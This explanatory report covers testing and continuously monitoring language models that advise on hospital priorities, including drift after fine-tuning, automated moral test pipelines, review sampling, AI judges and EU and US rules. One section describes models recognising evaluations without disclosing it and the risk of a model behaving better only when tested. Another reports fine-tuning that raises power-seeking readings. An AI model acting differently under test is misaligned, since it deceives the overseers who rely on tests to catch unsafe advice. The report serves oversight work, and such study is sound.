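Even a little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment with the 75% copy, Kaplan stopped the reasoning after 256 tokens, usually before the model had finished, and the measured drift still shrank from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or one repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, but the evidence for this is weaker.

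Kaplan had the classifier read the end of the reasoning as well as the answers. Less than 2% of replies had unacceptable reasoning followed by an acceptable answer, so the model doesn't appear to have been planning bad answers and then covering them up. He suggests that the fine-tuning, which used examples without any reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training influence the answer. Reasoning pushed every copy towards 100% acceptable answers, which left less room for differences. This explains part of the effect, but it can't account for a gap of 30 points.

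The main experiment may also have missed some drift because Kaplan asked again whenever the model ran out of tokens before answering. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the 75% copy showed a small but detectable drift of about 4 points. Anyone repeating such a test should record how many answers the model failed to finish and treat them the same way each time.

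Kaplan tested two small models, caused the drift on purpose, and trained only one copy of the model on most of the training mixtures. He did not test updates from a developer. It is unknown whether reasoning hides drift as well in a larger model. Even so, a hospital that tests its model with reasoning on and later turns reasoning off to save money is using a system it hasn't tested.

Kaplan also found that models refused fewer harmful requests after training on only correct medical advice. Llama's refusal rate fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 with reasoning off. He had not planned these comparisons in advance, but the results agree with earlier research. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own good records should check for the same drop in refusals.

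### Reading traits from the activations

For the internal readings in the experiment, Kaplan measured how far fine-tuning had moved each copy along seven directions, one for each trait. These directions are like the steering vectors described earlier.

In Qwen, the readings showed a change that did not appear in the answers with reasoning on. At 75% harmful training, the power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way to its value in the fully harmful copy, and self-interest with reasoning off had fallen by 71% of its full drop. The readings and behaviour matched less closely in Llama, though Kaplan says they moved together there too. At 75%, the power-seeking reading had covered 94% of its full shift, but self-interest had fallen by only 61% of its full drop. Kaplan also trained no copies of Llama with harmful shares between 0% and 75%.

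Activation readings are sensitive to changes in a model, but they don't show whether a change is harmful. Training on correct advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as much as the harmful content added afterwards. Yet the correct advice didn't make Qwen's answers on self-interest worse. It took a comparison with a matching harmless copy to measure how much of the shift came from the harmful answers. A hospital usually has no such copy of a developer's update, and it can't see a closed model's activations. Testing with reasoning turned off gave much of the same information from the answers alone.

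Two copies trained on the same data from different random starting points differed by up to about a fifth of the full shift on some traits. A small change in an internal measurement may therefore reflect only randomness in training.

### Tests that write and grade their own cases

A fixed set of test cases can become less useful over time. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) warn in *Machine Psychometrics* that developers optimise for a benchmark as it becomes influential, so it may end up measuring familiarity with the test. They recommend generating new scenarios, but this makes scores from different months harder to compare unless the old version of the model is still available to answer the new scenarios too.

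Jamshidi, Wazed Nafi and colleagues (2025), in *The Moral Consistency Pipeline*, describe a system that automatically generates moral questions, collects and scores the answers, and adjusts the mix of questions for the next cycle, with no human labels. They tested GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek model with 500 questions about fairness, privacy, transparency, coercion and alignment. The system classed 4.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers and 3.9% of DeepSeek's as unsafe, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

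No human judges the answers, so the scoring formulas set the standard. One part of the score checks the language for bias and tampering, and another penalises toxic content. The third, which the paper calls reasoning coherence, is the cosine similarity between the question and the answer after a program converts each to a list of numbers. An answer that repeated the question word for word would get a perfect score on this part. "Give the kidney to Patient A" and "Give the kidney to Patient B" would get almost the same score, so the measure would hardly change if the model switched from one patient to the other.

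As printed, the toxicity formula gives a completely harmless answer a score of 0.5, although the scale is supposed to run up to 1. Toxicity also lowers the ethical score by definition, which explains at least part of the strong negative correlation (−0.81) that the paper highlights between ethical quality and toxicity.

The system measures stability over time as 1 minus the average change in the overall score from one cycle to the next. A model that scores 0.3 in every cycle has perfect stability, as does one that always scores 0.9. Changes in the score are also ambiguous, because the mix of questions changes between cycles.

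A later paper from the same group, *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) by Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, tests how models respond under increasing pressure. Another model rewrites a harmless question to add time pressure, emotional distress, moral uncertainty, deception or a conflict of interest, and further rounds of conversation add more pressure. The researchers score each reply for toxicity, unsafe recommendations and failure to refuse, and define drift as the distance between the scores of successive replies. They tested Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and found patterns of deterioration that testing with a single question would miss.

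The test measures drift within one conversation, so a hospital would have to repeat it every month to learn whether the model itself had changed. The added pressure can also change what a good answer is. In the paper's example, the user first asks how to resolve a workplace dispute fairly. Later, the colleague is the user's close friend, the manager expects the user to support them, and the user has five minutes to decide. A sensible adviser would answer the second version differently.

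Unsafe recommendations and refusals are identified by matching word patterns and templates, so harmful advice that is politely worded, like the AI counsellor's, could easily be missed.

An imperfect grader can still help detect drift. Kaplan argues that a grader's errors mostly cancel out if it makes the same ones before and after a change. The exception is a change the grader doesn't detect. A grader that gives both kidney verdicts the same score misses a switch from one to the other, which is the change that matters most to the patients. People have to decide which differences between answers matter before a program can count them.

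### When the model recognises the test

A test set can only show how a model behaves on questions like those in the set. If the model can tell test questions from real requests, it may respond to them differently. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one pre-release test described by UK AISI in December 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.

The 96% figure counts every run in which the model's output raised the possibility of a test, even if the output went on to reject it. The figure also has to be compared with the rate in ordinary use. If the model's output raised that possibility in 96% of real conversations too, the figure would not show that the model distinguishes tests from real requests.

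*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure from Anthropic's own audit of the same model that comes closer to what a tester needs to know. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored how far awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. In 43% of transcripts, the score was high enough to link that awareness to a specific choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. A model that suspects it is being tested might become more cautious, or it might take a risk because it believes nobody can get hurt.

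A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the policy think tank IAPS, cites a UK AISI test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The model's predecessor identified fewer (72%) and disclosed more (11%). Counting how often a model writes "this looks like a test" will therefore miss most cases. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

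Models tend to recognise tests more often from one version to the next. This makes drift harder to detect than if recognition stayed constant and affected both rounds of testing equally. Suppose both versions of a hospital's model give unacceptable advice in 10% of cases they take to be real and 2% of cases they take to be tests. The old version recognises 30% of the test cases, so its failure rate on the test is (0.7 × 10%) + (0.3 × 2%) = 7.6%. The new version recognises 96% of them, so its rate is 2.3%. The hospital would see a large improvement, although its patients would still get unacceptable advice 10% of the time.

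The size of this problem in practice is uncertain. In the harvest game described earlier, telling two models that they were being evaluated changed one model's behaviour considerably but hardly affected the other's. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when their reasoning included statements that they were being tested.

Two judge models rated his own questions an average of 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test. But the questions that looked most like tests didn't show more or less drift than the others. In another of his experiments, Qwen read 100 examples of harmful advice. It then mentioned being tested when answering 75% of the questions, and its answers on self-interest didn't get worse.

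This is reassuring about unintended drift in small models. A model that deliberately behaved better during tests could pass any test it recognised. Kaplan suggests drawing test questions unpredictably from real use and checking internal readings where possible, but he did not try either method against such a model. A hospital would apply the first method by replaying past patients' cases through its full system, with the usual prompt, files and tools. It would still need to hide signs that the replay was a test, such as an appointment date six months in the past.

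## What continuous monitoring of a deployed system involves

Monitoring a model in use includes replaying past cases, which the hospital can do only if it keeps records from the first day.

Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 referrals a year for a specialist treatment and has too few places. A model reads each referral and recommends high, medium or low priority, and a doctor then decides. The figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any system of this kind.

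### Deciding what counts as a failure

The hospital first sorts the facts in a referral by whether they should affect priority. Urgency and expected benefit should, but race, postcode and the order of the paragraphs should not. People disagree about age, drinking and dependants, and the models in the kidney experiments also differed on them. An ethics committee therefore has to set a policy on each, such as counting age only where it changes the expected benefit. The hospital needs these policies so it can later check recommendations against them.

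The hospital also has to define a seriously wrong recommendation. The definition could include any advice that depended on a forbidden fact, and any that all three members of a review panel find unacceptable. Ordinary disagreement between doctors would not count.

Abbas and colleagues suggest that a hospital weigh some failures, such as an unnecessary appointment, against the staff time that the model saves. Severe harms get a fixed limit, and no saving can justify exceeding it. The limit must hold for each affected group as well as overall. Because loose limits make a hospital's system look acceptable, the hospital has an interest in setting them, so Abbas and colleagues want regulators, independent experts or the people at risk to help set the limits.

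### What to record

For every referral, the hospital stores:

- the model's name, version and settings, and the full system prompt
- the referral itself and any documents the system retrieved
- the model's advice and its stated reason
- the doctor's decision, with a reason if it differs from the advice
- what later happened to the patient

Doctors should also record their own priority for a random tenth of referrals before they see the model's. This takes about 83 hours a year, at five extra minutes per referral, and gives the hospital judgements that the model has not influenced.

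Monitoring will miss some use of a deployed system. For the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. One difficulty participants raised was that staff ask AI services work questions through personal accounts. If a doctor pastes a referral into a chatbot on a personal phone, the hospital has no record to review.

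### Random and targeted review

If a share *p* of recommendations is seriously wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one in 1,000 recommendations contains a serious error, a sample of 200 has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of including at least one. The hospital would need to sample about 3,000 recommendations to raise that chance to 95%.

| Share seriously wrong | Chance that 200 random files include at least one |
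|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 200 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 87% |
| 1 in 50 | 98% |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they read. If they recognise 70%, the 18% falls to 13%. Even if a sample of 200 contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 150 patients a year.

Targeted review is much better than random sampling at finding rare errors. The hospital can flag referrals where the doctor overruled the model, the model gave different advice when asked again, the patient complained, or the referral was in a language that the test cases hardly covered. Suppose the hospital flags 500 referrals a year, and these include six of the ten serious errors. Reviewing 200 of the 500 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one, while a random sample of the same size from all referrals would probably include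 none.

The targeted sample contains only the problems that someone thought to flag, so it can't replace the random one. Its error rate also can't be taken as the whole system's, because the flags select for bad cases. In this example, four of the serious errors are among the 9,500 referrals with no flag. A random sample of those referrals will rarely include one of the four, but it would probably reveal an unexpected fault that was common. The hospital therefore needs both samples, and it should put most of its reviewers' time into the flagged files.

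### Replays, group comparisons and appeals

To check whether a forbidden factor affects the advice, the hospital takes 300 past referrals, replaces each postcode with one from a poorer district, and runs both versions through the full system. Suppose the advice changes in 18 cases (6%), compared with six (2%) when the hospital runs the original twice. The 4-percentage-point difference corresponds to about 400 referrals a year in which the patient's address could change the advice. Reviewers reading one file at a time would be unlikely to notice, because each recommendation might look reasonable.

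Some attributes are harder to change on their own. Altering a patient's sex also changes the normal range for several blood tests, and a file that mentions a pregnancy no longer makes sense. Someone with medical knowledge has to check the altered files, or the test will measure how the model handles contradictions.

Comparing groups can reveal patterns that nobody chose to test for. An overall failure rate of about 1% could combine a rate of 0.7% for most patients with 6% for a group that makes up one patient in 20. A random sample of 200 would include only about ten people from that group, so the hospital has to sample it more heavily. A difference between groups is a reason to investigate, but it may come from differences in illness. Equal rates don't prove that a model is fair either, because opposite mistakes can cancel out.

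Appeals bring in facts that the file lacks, such as a test result. But patients can appeal only if they know about the model and the decision, and those with time, confidence and fluent English will appeal more. The hospital should use appeals to find cases to review, but never take a low number of appeals as a sign that the advice is fair.

### Thresholds, an owner and a fallback

The hospital should decide how it will respond before it sees the results, when nobody yet has a reason to explain them away.

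| Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that depended on a forbidden fact | One confirmed case | Review all similar referrals that week |
| The same | Three confirmed cases in three months | Suspend the model for that kind of referral |
| Extra changes of advice when only the postcode differs | 3 percentage points | Investigate, and warn doctors meanwhile |
| Unexplained change of version, prompt or tools | Any | Use the manual procedure until retesting is complete |

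The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. It asks for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. In this hospital, one doctor should be able to switch off the model without asking the manager whose waiting-list target depends on the model.

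A clinic can realistically switch the system off only if it can work without it. Staff should practise the manual procedure a few days each year, which also produces decisions to compare with the model's. For longer-term faults, Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet) mentions asking the supplier for an update, phasing the system out, buying another one, or changing training and workflows.

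### Retesting after a change

Retesting everything after each small edit would be expensive, so the hospital has to match the test to the change. Abraham and Bucknall propose a scheme for developers that a hospital could adapt:

- A large shift in abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, calls for a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable shift in behaviour under the same model name calls for updated documentation.
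- A change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or a search tool, calls for disclosure within a fixed time.

Abbas and colleagues offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. They recommend testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. They also suggest measuring how often an update changes the type of outcome, such as whether the system answers or passes the case to a person. That measure takes little effort, but it would miss every referral where the advice changed from high to low priority, so the hospital has to compare the priorities too.

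### When there is no agreed answer, or no outcome

Reviewers will disagree about many referrals. Two of them should judge each file separately, without seeing the doctor's decision or the model's advice, and the hospital should record their disagreements. If both find high and medium priority defensible, either answer from the model is acceptable. This is a low standard for individual recommendations, so the hospital must also use the replays and group comparisons to check for unfair patterns across them, such as the model choosing the lower priority whenever the patient is disabled.

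Rao and colleagues cite research that found a strong desire to monitor deployed systems against ethical requirements, but limited guidance on how to do it. A workshop participant told NIST, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

Reviewers can only partly judge the model's decisions from patient outcomes. The benefit of a treatment may take years to appear, by which time the developer has probably replaced the model. When a patient gets low priority and never receives the treatment, nobody learns how well it would have worked. So if a model wrongly predicts that older patients benefit little, few of them will be treated, leaving few results that could reveal the mistake. Reviewers can look for this mistake by checking the model's medical claims against outside trials. Even if the claims are true, the ethics committee still has to decide whether older patients should have lower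 priority.

### Doctors who follow the model

The programme assumes that a doctor will stop bad advice. Abbas and colleagues note that reviewers tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, and cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that found the effect in experts as well as novices. Reading the model's arguments may also shift a doctor's judgement, as happened in the chatbot experiments.

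If doctors accept 98% of recommendations, the model may be very good or the doctors may have stopped checking. The hospital can find out which by planting errors. Over a year, it shows doctors 50 recommendations that the review panel agrees are seriously wrong, and corrects each one before it can affect a patient. If the doctors reject 35, they catch about 70% of serious errors, give or take roughly 13 percentage points. About three of the ten real serious errors a year would then get through. This assumes planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier to spot, the estimate will overstate how many real errors the doctors catch.

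Asking doctors to commit to a priority before they see the advice should make their judgement more independent, but it takes up some of the time the model was meant to save. The pace of work also matters. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that people "may not be able to keep up with the speed and complexity" of live monitoring. At 200 referrals a week and five minutes each, checking takes about 17 hours of a doctor's week. If the hospital allows only one minute each, it has effectively decided that the doctor will approve most of the advice.

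### AI judges

A second model could read all 10,000 recommendations and flag suspicious ones. Suppose it flags 90% of serious errors and 2% of acceptable advice. It would flag nine of the ten errors and about 200 acceptable recommendations, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. This would still be a valuable filter, because people would read about 210 files instead of 10,000. But the share of recommendations flagged, 2.1%, couldn't be used as an estimate of the error rate without a correction, because the true rate is 0.1%.

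The 90% is also hard to establish. Ten real errors a year are too few to test the judge on, so the hospital has to use planted ones. The judge may also miss the same kinds of error as the model it checks, and AI graders can have their own biases, such as the preference for firm wording described earlier. A judge from another developer may miss different errors, but both models learned from much of the same text, so people should also read a random sample of what the judge did not flag. The hospital must retest the judge after each update to it, or a change in the judge could look like a change in the advice.

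### Privacy and access to the model

The records needed for this monitoring are medical files. Removing names does not always protect patients' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity in an incident report can identify someone. They also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Monthly totals protect patients but hide individual bad recommendations, while full transcripts reveal both the recommendations and the patients. A hospital can give a few reviewers access to full files and everyone else the totals, and it can limit replays to systems already cleared to hold patient data.

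Comparing groups requires especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) extends an existing legal basis for using such data to find and correct bias. That basis previously covered only providers, the companies that develop or sell high-risk systems. It now also covers deployers, the organisations that use them, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

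Hospitals usually can't inspect the model. Rao and colleagues mention an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of its training data, and the team without them failed. A hospital has less access than that, and may not know exactly what it is running. Abraham and Bucknall found that a model sold under one name can behave differently depending on which company hosts it. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not.

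Better access is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed model by a code computed from its contents, so customers can check that they are using the exact version they tested. A large hospital group could ask for this in its contract, along with advance notice of changes and permission to run its own tests.

### What the law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act places most of its monitoring duties on high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes that these include systems for triaging emergency patients. The Act's list also covers systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for healthcare services, and AI in medical devices can count as high-risk through a separate route. The list does not mention organs or other scarce treatments, so whether the hospital's model is high-risk would depend on its intended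 purpose.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If using the system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Keeping logs for only six months would not be enough for this hospital, which may wait years to learn how a patient fared.

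Providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, guidance with a template for that plan is due by 2 September 2027. Providers must also report serious incidents. The Commission's *Article 73* page gives a general limit of 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, with shorter limits of 10 days for a death and two days for widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under this Act, providers of AI medical devices report only breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Other harms fall under the rules for medical devices.

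Most of these duties have not yet begun. The July 2026 amendment postponed the core rules for high-risk systems, including deployers' duties, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The articles on providers' monitoring and incident reports are in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports. That earlier date probably has little practical effect, because the amendment also postponed the provisions that define a high-risk system, and systems on the market before the new dates are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

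In the United States, the NIST report describes problems but imposes no requirements. It divides monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects on human flourishing. Workshop participants focused more on how people interact with systems than the 87 reviewed papers did, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected this area. Monitoring effects on human flourishing comes closest to ethics, but the report lists the lack of measures for benefits to people as an unsolved problem.

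The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI software that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and hospitals have reporting duties too. Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes, including how they will test them. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including drift. Some software that only advises clinicians does not count as a device, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for the advice. That condition would be hard to meet if a language model's explanation left out a factor that drove its advice.

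| Source | Main concern | Bearing on moral choices |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties of deployers | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Human oversight covers all advice, but the Act sets no standard for a fair priority |
| EU incident reports | Serious harm and breaches of rights | Covers unlawful discrimination |
| NIST report | Methods and gaps | Raises wider effects on people, without agreed measures |
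| FDA device rules | Safety and effectiveness | Little, unless a choice causes an injury |

Suppose a model gives more weight to the years of life a patient stands to gain, and an update gives more weight to time spent waiting. Both versions could be safe and lawful, and the update could change whether hundreds of patients receive treatment without triggering a report under any of these rules. The hospital would need its own retests to detect the change and its own policy to require that someone approve it.

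### The case against heavy monitoring

Cost is the most practical objection. The programme needs doctors' time, statistical skill and a working manual procedure, and participants in the NIST workshops also named administrative burden and difficulty hiring qualified staff. A small clinic may be unable to afford it. Abbas and colleagues answer that review should either be worth its cost or be necessary to stay within the limits on severe harm. They add that a system that sends most cases to people may be safe but economically pointless. If a clinic can't afford the checks that its own limits require, the model isn't really saving it money.

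A second objection is that monitoring reassures people more than it should. A manager who sees a year of clean samples may conclude the advice is fair, even though 200 clean files can't rule out 150 serious errors a year. Doctors may also check less carefully because they believe someone else is watching. Reporting what each check could have missed reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Some checks may do more harm than good if staff treat them as a guarantee.

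Monitoring is also surveillance of patients and staff. If the hospital records every departure from the model's advice and asks doctors to justify it, agreeing becomes easier than disagreeing, and the monitoring increases the deference it was meant to detect. Asking doctors to justify a random share of their agreements as well would make the effort more equal. The hospital can also promise not to use the records to discipline doctors, but this only helps if they believe it.

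### Decisions that people might keep for themselves

Some people would keep models out of such decisions however well a hospital monitored them. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to do certain tasks even if they can. For the referrals, one reason would be that a patient who loses a place deserves an explanation from someone who can change the decision and answer for it. Another is that a model's accuracy can't settle who has the right to decide when reasonable people disagree about whether age should count.

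EU data protection law already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Having a doctor make the final decision, as this hospital does, seems to address that concern unless doctors accept nearly everything the system suggests. In that case the hospital has in practice delegated the decision to the system, and it could estimate how far by counting how many of the planted errors doctors accept.

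Rules already allocate scarce treatment. Eurotransplant, which coordinates organ donation in eight European countries, ranks kidney patients with a points system. Defenders of delegation can cite this precedent, but it supports using formulas more than using language models. People chose and published the points, and a patient's doctor can check the calculation. Nobody publishes how much weight a language model gives to age, and changing the prompt can alter that weight.

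Another reply is that doctors are also inconsistent and biased, so refusing a good model could leave more patients with the wrong priority. The hospital can test this by asking its panel to judge decisions made with and without the model, without telling the panel which are which. If the model helps, that is a strong argument for using it as an adviser, but it doesn't give the model the authority to decide what should count.

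Using the model more narrowly avoids much of the dispute. The model could extract the diagnosis, test results and waiting time from each referral, and a published formula could turn them into a priority that a doctor may overrule. The hospital could check the extraction with ordinary accuracy tests, since it has right answers, and the moral weights would stay in the formula, where anyone can read and challenge them.
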